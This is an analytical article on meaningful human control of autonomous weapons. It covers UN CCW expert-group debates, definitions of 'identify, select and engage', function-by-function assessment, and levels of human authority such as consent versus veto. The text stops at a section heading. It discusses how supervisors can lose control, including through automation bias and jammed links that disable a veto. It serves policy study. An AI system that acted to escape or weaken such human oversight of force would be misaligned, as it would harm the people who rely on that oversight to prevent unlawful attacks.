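# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: assessing authority, time to intervene and supervision for each function

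## What meaningful human control is and why it is hard to judge

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people govern a weapon's use of force well enough to keep it lawful, to stop failures and to answer for the result. The requirement comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call killer robots. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and engage (attack) targets without a person intervening in those tasks. Since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work. Most of the governments involved accept that people must keep some kind of control, but they disagree about what it consists of and have no common test for deciding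 whether a particular weapon allows it.

### A definition that takes in old weapons

Under the usual definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without any human intervention after its activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) give this definition in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses nearly the same words, as does the characterization that the GGE adopted in September 2026, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

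The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and a radar, a fixed rule about speed and heading, and a gun are enough to meet it. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a system still qualifies when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets in advance, such as what kind of object to hit.

The definition therefore covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. Amoroso and Tamburrini list it with other existing weapons: systems that protect armoured vehicles by intercepting rockets, a robotic sentry for the border between the two Koreas, guided munitions that find targets out of sight of the launching aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target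 to dive on. Few people object to the Phalanx. It repeats a small set of actions in fairly uncluttered surroundings, it poses little risk to civilians, and a crew watches it and can shut it down.

Some states have tried to keep such weapons out of the discussion. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), they included in their definitions the claim that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". This is understandable, since nobody wants to give up a working missile defence because it is called autonomous. But "autonomous" describes what a machine can do unaided, and both acceptable and unacceptable weapons may meet that description. Most parties to the debate have looked to human control to distinguish them.

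### The law that control has to serve

Control matters in large part because of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object's status can change. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers for a time but returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

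Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An ammunition lorry is a lawful target, but a commander may have to hold off attacking it while it is parked beside a full school. A sensor cannot measure whether the harm would be excessive. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, holds that such judgements rest on values and on an interpretation of the particular situation rather than on numbers or technical indicators, and concludes that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable.

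The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling the attack off if the facts change. A commander who has ordered a strike on a bridge must try to stop it if a column of refugees starts to cross.

All three rules bind people. The GGE's draft of December 2025 states that the law places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Even if a weapon picks its own target an hour after launch, someone must have made the judgements the law requires, with good enough information to make them.

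### Where the phrase came from

The British non-profit organisation Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review new weapons and determine whether their use would be unlawful. In a 2017 paper, the organisation proposed that these reviews also examine whether a new weapon allows enough human control. It added that reviewers would need a new legal obligation to apply, because a weapon review only checks a weapon against existing rules.

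The fullest early account of meaningful human control is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for the diplomats in Geneva by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. It starts from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly considered unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. The second premise explains why control must be "meaningful". If any human involvement were enough, a weapon could meet the standard even though the machine made every real decision.

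From there they derived four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings in which it will work;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They placed these elements before, during and after the use of force. They tied control to the single attack, at the tactical level, so that a general's order to open a campaign could not count as control over each strike within it. They did this because the law does not specify in practical terms how large an "attack" may be. Users of a weapon that can hit scattered objects over a wide area for many hours are tempted to call the whole operation one attack. The wider the area, the less the commander knows about the place where any given strike will land.

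Roff and Moyes left open how much of each element is enough. In their account, the word "meaningful" mostly signals that the policy community still has to define the control it wants. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) said the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier, and noted that its content still had to be specified. The vagueness was useful in 2013, when the aim was to get governments talking, but it helps much less when an official has to approve or reject a particular weapon.

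Amoroso and Tamburrini later approached the content of human control by asking what it is for, and named three purposes. The person should act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive damage. The person should be someone who can be held legally responsible when the weapon causes wrongful harm. And the person should ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. An arrangement can serve some of these purposes better than others. For example, an officer who signs the launch order may be fully accountable but have no means of preventing a malfunction.

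### Three rival phrases

Governments have mostly avoided "meaningful human control" in the texts they negotiate. Three other formulas have competed with it, and they differ in substance.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from its Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The phrase refers to a person's judgment in deciding to use force, and does not by itself require any means of steering or stopping the weapon afterwards. "Appropriate" also lets the level vary, as the US delegation intended. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote its statement in Geneva that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" should apply to every context.

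"Context-appropriate human judgement and control", the formula in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, keeps that flexibility and adds the word "control". Article 36 describes control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the functioning of a technology. A commander might study an area with care, judge an attack lawful and launch, after which civilians drive into the area and nobody can recall the weapon. The commander has exercised judgement but lacks the control to put a new judgement into effect. The formula did not settle when control has to take place. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while the weapon selects and engages, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, beforehand.

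The third formula, "control and human judgement", displaced the second in the GGE's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026. The new word order puts "human" only before "judgement". The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations understood the significance of this change. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over the operation, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, operating limits and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, but that the judgement must stay human. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" suggests a machine could control itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because judgement determines what the law requires and control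 makes that judgement effective.

Norway was very sceptical of the inversion and regarded the old phrase as already a major concession. It could accept the new order if the text also required that people keep the capacity to act on their judgements, including when circumstances change. Singapore thought a similar Irish proposal impossible to carry out because an air-defence system has only seconds to meet a threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant direct control, only that when the law requires a judgement, people can apply it to the weapon at that moment. This partly answers Singapore's objection, since the law may not require a new judgement in the last seconds before a missile hits a ship, but it would not justify a weapon that searches for hours while no one can control it.

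According to the United Nations transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross took the view that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

The new word order prevailed, and the Chair spoke of a requirement of "control and human judgement" when presenting the adopted report, according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that it does not read the words as creating any legal standard beyond existing IHL. So although the states share a phrase, an assessor still has to examine a particular weapon to judge whether it satisfies that phrase.

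### Why one verdict on a whole weapon misleads

Three weapons show how little the label "autonomous" reveals.

**The ship's close-in gun**, a Phalanx type, uses radar to search for fast objects heading towards the ship. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires on an incoming missile on its own. The crew can switch it off, but an attack is over in seconds.

**The loitering munition** flies to an area that its operators have marked out and searches it for vehicles. The Israeli Harpy NG is a real weapon that operates the same way, and Amoroso and Tamburrini say it can patrol such an area for several hours. People set the area, the time and the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The weapon then selects which vehicle to strike.

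**The small attack drone** carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its operator flies it and marks a vehicle on the screen. The drone steers itself into the vehicle over the last stretch, so the attack can continue even if jamming cuts the radio link.

A person has chosen the drone's target and a machine steers the drone, whereas sailors steer the ship and its gun picks out the missile. Calling both "partly autonomous" is accurate but unhelpful, because it doesn't specify which functions the machine performs. The drone and the munition can look alike in their last seconds, when each is a small aircraft diving on a vehicle with nobody steering. They differ in how the target was chosen earlier. In the United Nations transcript, the GGE's Chair, discussing the 2026 characterization, distinguished between a formation that personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets within which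 the system determines what to attack. The drone's marked vehicle is a choice of the first kind, and "vehicles in this valley" is a class.

Requiring a single level of control for all weapons fails for the same reason. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider three candidates. A ban on all autonomy in selecting and attacking targets would outlaw the ship's gun, and hardly anyone wants that. A rule that a weapon may act freely inside limits fixed beforehand suits targets known and located in advance, but civilians may enter the loitering munition's area after launch. A rule that a person must always be able to override the machine becomes a formality if the weapon acts too fast for the person to intervene. It also leaves the supervisor open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

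Even what counts as "the weapon" can change. Article 36 describes an armed drone under direct human control whose owners reconfigure it to receive targeting instructions from a separate computer. The aircraft and its warhead stay the same but the person's role changes completely, so someone who assessed only the aircraft would miss this change.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a report for a joint project with the Red Cross, SIPRI (2020), asked what type and degree of human control is required in practice. The question becomes manageable once an assessor stops putting it to the weapon as a whole and puts it to each function, that is, each distinct task such as navigation, sensing, classification or engagement. Four things then need an answer:

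1. **Authority.** Who may start, approve, veto or stop the function at a given moment: a person, the machine or both?
2. **Time.** Between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment at which a command to stop can still prevent the harm, can a person act?
3. **Supervision.** Do the people watching in fact notice errors and act on them?
4. **Stage.** At which point in the weapon's life do people exercise the control: in design, testing, legal review, command or operation, or in the review after use?

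Strong control in one respect, such as authority, can hide weak control in another, such as time to intervene. The crew of the ship's gun has full authority to stop it but almost no time, so most human control over it lies in the decision to switch it to automatic and in the work of those who tested it. The loitering munition leaves hours in which to intervene, but they are of little use if it sends back no picture of what it has found. The drone's operator personally chooses the target seconds before impact, but may then have no working link to reverse that choice.

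## How a weapon's autonomy is divided into functions

To judge a weapon function by function, an assessor needs a list of its functions. Psychologists, arms-control researchers, humanitarian lawyers and air forces have each drawn up their own lists for different purposes, and these lists divide the same weapon's functions differently.

### Four schemes and their purposes

The most general scheme comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work of an automated system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They illustrated the scheme with air traffic control, not weapons. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a radar system may collect and sort all the data while a controller makes every decision. The scheme helps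 designers choose how much to automate at each stage, considering the operator's workload and understanding of the situation.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) to show diplomats what armed forces already automate. The survey sorts autonomy into five areas: mobility (moving), targeting (finding and attacking targets), intelligence (processing information), interoperability (working alongside other machines, as in a swarm) and health management (checking the system's own condition). A weapon may have a great deal of autonomy in one area and none in another. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of treating autonomous weapons as one category.

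The International Committee of the Red Cross had the narrower aim of separating automation that raises legal and ethical concerns from automation that does not, such as flight control or self-diagnosis. It called the first kind "critical functions" and in 2014 listed four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that a year later the committee reduced these to two, selecting and attacking, by making "select" cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon now use some version of that pair.

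Armed forces have their own sequence for attacking a target that appears at short notice, which soldiers often call the kill chain. The steps are find (detect something), fix (establish where it is), track (keep it under observation), target (choose a response and obtain approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). NATO's version adds "exploit" before "assess".

Five functions are enough to compare these schemes and to examine a particular weapon.

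| Function | Human factors stages | SIPRI's areas | Red Cross's critical functions (2015) | Military sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation**: moving the weapon to and within an area | All four, applied to movement | Mobility | None | No step of its own; serves find, track and engage |
| **Sensing**: detecting objects and following them | Acquiring information | Targeting, intelligence | Select (search, detect, track) | Find, fix, track |
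| **Classification**: working out what an object is | Analysing information | Targeting, intelligence | Select (identify) | Find, fix |
| **Engagement**: committing force to a target and applying it | Deciding, acting | Targeting | Select (final choice), attack | Target, engage |
| **Accountability**: establishing who decided what, and answering for it | None | None | None | None; assess supplies some evidence |

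The fit is imperfect. Interoperability and health management have no row, because a broken data link or an undetected fault can affect any of the functions. Choosing between several possible targets lies on the border between classification and engagement. If the loitering munition detects two vehicles, determining that both match its target profile is classification, but choosing which one to dive on is part of engagement because it commits the weapon to using force.

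The accountability row is almost empty because accountability is a task for people. The "assess" step in the military sequence covers whether the strike destroyed the vehicle, whereas accountability means establishing who chose to attack it, what they knew, and who answers for the attack if the vehicle was an ambulance. A weapon can store video and sensor data that help an investigator, but it cannot take responsibility or face a court. An assessor therefore has no degree of automation to measure here, but can usefully check whether the other four functions leave enough records for a person to trace what happened.

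### A definition with blanks to fill in

These schemes all imply that calling a weapon "autonomous" is incomplete without saying which functions are autonomous. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, draft of November 2026) makes this part of the definition.

Lundgren and Wood think existing definitions of autonomous weapons are either too broad or too narrow. The usual one, a system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, is too broad for most purposes. Read loosely, it covers both a drone armed with missiles and a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Britain's defence ministry once used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Other narrow definitions require a weapon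 to change its own internal states or even its own programming. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so these definitions make any autonomous weapon unlawful to use.

One way to define an autonomous weapon is to start with a base definition: a machine-based weapon system that, if it functions properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes combat dogs and human soldiers. "If it functions properly" means the rules still apply to a weapon while one of its sensors is broken. Anyone using the definition can then add the characteristics their purpose requires. The two most important are the level of autonomy and the functions that have it. Others include whether the weapon attacks people or objects, whether its makers designed it to be lethal, and whether it operates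 in a swarm.

For the loitering munition, the completed definition might be "an anti-materiel weapon system with a high level of autonomy in navigation, sensing, classification and engagement that, after launch, can patrol an area, detect vehicles, match them to a stored profile and strike one without human input at the time". This is more informative than "autonomous weapon" because readers learn from it that the machine performs every function between launch and impact, and that it attacks vehicles.

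Writing out the template also reveals two gaps. First, it has a single blank for the level of autonomy, which applies to every function on the list, although Lundgren and Wood themselves point out that levels can differ between tasks. The munition needs a separate entry for each function. In navigation, it sets its own route within a boundary that people drew. In classification, it matches what it detects against a profile that people wrote. In engagement, no person has chosen the particular vehicle. Second, the template has no common scale. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a matter of degree and ask users to state what their levels mean, so two assessors who both write "high" may mean different things.

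The small attack drone's entry would be much shorter because the drone only tracks one marked vehicle and steers into it. Lundgren and Wood consider it far less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find a target and hand the tracking to a person. Each arrangement gives one task to the machine and one to the person, so the two would score the same on a count of automated functions, even though the machine has a different function in each.

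### Where "identify", "select" and "engage" begin and end

The template is clear only if its verbs are clear. "Engage" has caused little trouble, since everyone takes it to mean applying force to a target, but the GGE has debated for years what "identify" and "select" mean.

Part of the difficulty is that armed forces select targets in several steps. Sari describes NATO's procedure for planned attacks, in which every step rules out some possible targets. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the kinds of target that may be considered. Staff then locate candidates and gather intelligence on them, and others check the quality of that intelligence. A formal review determines whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. Planners rank the remaining candidates, and the commander approves a list. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that the object in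 front of them is the one on the list.

An autonomous weapon could take over all, some or none of this. Sari regards the first possibility as unrealistic for now, because a deployed weapon lacks the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. The most cited case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition. A UN panel of experts reported its use in Libya in 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the weapon developed and validated its own targets. At the other extreme, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target. In the hard cases between these extremes, people choose a category, such as a type of radar or vehicle, and the weapon finds a member of it.

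In such a case, the people who chose the category, the machine that found the instance, or both could be said to have "selected" the target. The GGE has changed its wording on this several times. In 2019 it referred to autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target". A draft of November 2024 used "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the Chair shortened this to "select and engage", explaining that selecting includes identifying. Many delegations liked the shorter formula because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared that merging them would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons that the Group was not discussing. In September 2025 "identify" was restored and defined as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined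 profile. The draft of December 2025 kept the verb but dropped the definition.

A 2025 background paper by the Chair shows why agreement was hard. It distinguished three types of identification. The first takes place during development, before activation, as when engineers write the loitering munition's target profile. The second takes place after activation and is very broad, covering finding new targets and judging them lawful, matching an object to a general profile, and recognising one intended target. The munition matches an object to a profile when it classifies a shape below as a vehicle of the right type. The third type consists only of recognising the intended target, which is all the small drone does when it tracks the vehicle its operator marked.

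Sari finds five meanings in the Group's records: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, building the profile in advance, and legally classifying the object as a military objective. The most dangerous mistake is to confuse matching a profile with legal classification, because correctly matching a lorry to the profile "lorry" does not show that attacking it is lawful.

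What a definition covers also depends on whether it joins the functions with "and" or "or". With "and", a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to count as autonomous, so its owner can avoid the label by having someone approve every target the machine proposes without really looking. With "or", autonomy in any one function is enough, which brings in ordinary homing missiles. Sari thinks that neither word solves the problem. When people do all the identifying or all the selecting, they have in effect chosen the target themselves, so most of the half-automated arrangements that "or" is supposed to catch turn out to be cases of human choice. Sari would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and then ask which parts of the selection people perform and which the machine performs. That is a better question than which conjunction to use, but no definition can establish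 whether the person who approves the targets is really checking them, so somebody still has to find out.

The division of labour also has legal consequences. The rule on precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In Sari's reading, this duty concerns the actual object that the weapon will hit, not the class it belongs to. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. On this reading, a commander who launches a loitering munition cannot complete the verification at launch, because nobody yet knows which object it will strike. Sari contrasts this with the Red Cross's position, which suggests that the operator must complete it by then. The proportionality assessment is also affected, since it presupposes a verified military target.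 If Sari is right, a weapon that classifies targets on its own does some of the fact-finding the duty requires after the people who owe that duty have stopped watching.

### The characterization of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and paragraph 25 gives what it calls a working characterization. Lundgren and Wood quote the core wording, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The wording includes all three verbs and joins them with "and".

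Before the adoption, the Chair put two understandings on record, which appear in the United Nations transcript of the meeting. According to the first, whether a weapon meets the characterization depends on its capability, and the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The weapon's design purpose and primary function don't matter, and the Group had considered proposals based on them without adopting any. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the characterization by describing it as a reconnaissance aircraft that also carries a warhead.

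On the Chair's broad reading, the ship's close-in gun falls within paragraph 25 if it can kill, even though the navy bought it to stop missiles. Lundgren and Wood object that a system built only to destroy objects can still cause deaths, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They would prefer to speak of weapons designed to be lethal. The breadth is less of a concern because characterizing a weapon does not forbid it. A test of design purpose would also depend heavily on what the designers chose to write down.

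According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the draft defined "lethal" early in the September 2025 session as the capacity to cause death to a person. Later that week, it said only that non-lethal uses do not take a system out of the characterization. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wants the word removed altogether because lethality is an effect and not a property of a weapon. Lundgren and Wood similarly point out that a hammer can be lethal or not depending on its use. The Chair's understanding ties the reference to loss of life to capability, which makes the word "lethal" matter less, though it still excludes a weapon that could not kill anyone.

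Under the Chair's second understanding, in paragraph 25, a weapon stays inside the characterization when people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, and falls outside it when they have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". A group counts as specific only if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined it themselves, which is how the Chair distinguishes a formation from a class.

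Suppose the loitering munition's operators tell it to attack armoured vehicles in a valley. They have named a class of target, so the weapon falls within the recorded understanding. If a reconnaissance crew instead spots a column of six armoured vehicles on the valley road and the operators send the munition against that column, they have determined a specific group. The weapon then falls outside the understanding, although it will still pick which of the six to hit. It also has to find the column again. If it does so by looking for armoured vehicles on that road, it is applying a description that a different column may fit an hour later. The recorded understanding does not specify how certain it must be that the column the weapon finds is the one the crew saw.

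A weapon that falls outside paragraph 25 can therefore still perform functions that call for scrutiny. The paragraph also does not have the force of a treaty. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

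### Are the functions too entangled to judge apart?

Sari argues that identification and selection cannot be fully separated. If so, the whole method of assessing human control function by function may fail. The engineering also suggests that the functions are hard to separate. Each function uses the output of the one before it, so errors carry over from one to the next. A neural network that detects vehicles in video often returns a position and a label in a single step, with no gap between sensing and classification. Human decisions depend on earlier functions too, because an operator who approves a target is judging the picture that the sensors and software have produced.

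Suppose smoke covers half of a bus, so that the munition's classifier receives the outline of a lorry and correctly matches it to the target profile. The engagement function then works as designed and hits the object it was given. An assessor who tested classification and engagement separately, with clear images, would have passed both.

Examining the functions one at a time does not require assuming that they are independent, although their dependence on each other is a serious problem for anyone who does assume it. A mechanic inspects brakes and tyres separately even though the stopping distance depends on both. Sari similarly divides target verification, which the law treats as a single undertaking, into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps concerned. Sari then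 asks whether a person or the machine performs each step. The argument against separating "identify" from "select" is about definitions, because counting automated functions is a poor way to decide which weapons belong in a category. We still need to know who or what performs each function in a given weapon.

This reply requires the assessor to record, for each function, what it receives from the previous one, how good that input is likely to be in the field, and whether a person can check it at that point. Where the machine produces no intermediate result to check, as with the network that returns position and label together, it makes sense to treat the two functions as one and test them jointly. Even if each function passes its own test, the weapon as a whole may still fail. In the bus example, the defect is in the handover between functions, because the classifier received an outline with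 no indication that smoke had hidden half of the object.

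## Who may start, approve or stop each function

Who performs a function and who has power over it are separate questions. The ship's gun fires on its own, but a sailor may switch it off. An authority state records who has power over one function at one moment. An approval is permission that the function needs before it can go ahead. A veto blocks the function before it takes effect, and a stop ends it once it is under way. The record also needs to include the default, which is what the weapon does if nobody intervenes.

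*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for software agents that defend computer networks, shows how exact such a record can be. The agent is in one of four states. In the advisory state, it proposes an action and a person ratifies it. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only where someone can undo the action within a set time, such as cutting one computer off from the network. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards. The halt state suspends it. A transition function, δ(current state, event) = next state, sets in advance how an alarm, an override or a fault moves the agent between states.

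A weapon's functions could have the same kind of record. Navigation can have a reversible state, because a munition flying the wrong way can turn round, but engagement would have none because nobody can undo a strike.

### Loops and levels

Most debate about authority describes the human as in, on or out of the loop. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson, 2020) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine operates without reporting back to its user.

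Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College, treat "in the loop" as another name for the semi-autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's directive, but the terms match poorly. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and the category includes "fire and forget" missiles. The operator of such a missile is in the loop when choosing the target but not after launch, so the label means little unless people specify which function it describes, and when.

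Numbered scales are more exact. In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the version later writers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts alone. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

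*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts this research to weapons and defines five levels of human control. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons.

| Sharkey's level | Nearest on the ten-level scale | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | No attack | Ideal |
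| 2. The program lists targets and a person chooses | 2–3 | No attack | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3. The program selects a target and a person must approve | 4–5 | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4. The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Attack | Unacceptable |
| 5. The program selects and attacks with no person involved | 7–10 | Attack | Unacceptable |

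At level 3, the weapon attacks only if a human approves, whereas at level 4 it attacks unless a human vetoes. Sharkey already rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. More time or a better display might reduce that bias, but the difference in default between the two levels would remain however people behaved.

Amoroso and Tamburrini kept the five levels but reworded the fourth so that the program selects and engages targets while a supervisor keeps the power to override its choices and abort the attack. Unlike Sharkey's wording, theirs does not guarantee the supervisor a pause, however short, before the attack. The fifth level also groups weapons that report each strike with weapons that don't, although a crew that receives reports can at least stop the next strike.

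The level can also differ between functions of the same weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the example of the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. With precision-guided munitions, by contrast, people choose the target and the munition triggers itself.

### Consent and veto

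A consent rule lets the system act only if a person approves, while a veto rule lets it act unless a person objects. The two look much the same when an attentive operator examines every target and answers in time, but if no answer comes, the system acts only under the veto rule.

A weapon that needs an operator's consent holds fire if the operator is silent, whereas a weapon that the operator can only veto attacks, even if the operator is silent because they are unsure, busy with another screen, or dead. This is a large part of Sharkey's objection to level 4. The law of armed conflict requires attackers who are in doubt about a person's status to treat that person as a civilian, but under a veto rule the attack goes ahead if the operator is in doubt and does not respond.

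A lost radio link has the same effect as silence from the operator, except that the operator may not know that the weapon has stopped receiving their commands. Under veto, an enemy can therefore take away the supervisor's ability to stop the weapon by jamming the link, without disabling the weapon itself. A designer can prevent this by making the weapon hold fire whenever it stops receiving a regular signal. This in effect brings back consent, since each signal renews the permission to continue. But if a transmitter sends the signal automatically, the signal shows only that the link works, not that anyone is watching.

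A weakness of consent is that it outlasts the moment when the person gives it. An operator who approves a strike and then loses the link cannot withdraw the approval, so an assessor has to ask what each approval covers and when it lapses. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gives an extreme case in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The CBU-105 bomb glides to a group of vehicles that an operator has chosen and releases 40 small warheads, each of which picks its own vehicle within seconds. Separate consent for each warhead would take 40 operators, and Work concludes that requiring a human in or on the loop at every step is impractical. His example shows that one approval may have to cover 40 strikes, but not whether it should. That depends on how sure the operator is about what else is in the area, which can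 reach 15 acres when the bomb releases its warheads from higher up.

Requiring consent is also not always safer than allowing a veto. If the ship's gun needs consent and its crew fail to answer, the missile hits the ship, so a veto may well save more lives over open water. Navigation can't stop while the system waits for consent, because an aircraft that stops flying falls. Consent also guarantees only that somebody answers, not that they use judgment. Like Roff and Moyes, the US delegation in Geneva, which Firlej and Taeihagh quote, saw little judgment in an operator "only reflexively pressing a button".

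### The right, the means and the information

An entry such as "the commander may stop the attack" can mean that the commander has the right to stop it, has the technical means to do so, or knows enough to do so well. A commander often has some of these but not all. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. In Work's account, it could fly as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It had no data link, which would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

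Suppose a commander had launched a LOCAAS and then learned that a civilian convoy was crossing the search area. The commander would have had the authority to call off the attack, and a duty to try under the rule on precautions. But without a link to the weapon, the commander could not have sent the order or known whether the weapon was diving on a launcher or a fuel lorry. The US never fielded LOCAAS. Defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search.

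A link would have made it possible to intervene, but would not necessarily have provided the understanding needed to decide whether to. The commanders of the USS *Vincennes* had the right and the means to hold fire in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Work attributes the mistake to the overload of facing threats from aircraft and gunboats at once, and thinks better data processing might have prevented it.

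The US directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It also requires the interface to give clear feedback on "system status". A display showing that the weapon is armed and searching could meet that wording without giving the operator any information about the vehicle below.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) keeps these matters apart by scoring understanding, prediction, override, time and audit separately. Override scores 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. A score of 0.5 is a reasonable summary of a design, but it doesn't show whether the channel will work in a particular attack, and jamming makes it most likely to fail in battle. *SecODD* instead estimates the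 probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time, given its state at that moment. The estimate is based on logs of how staff acknowledged alarms, the availability of the override channel, and proof that someone was on call. An armed force could collect similar records during exercises.

### How authority changes during a mission

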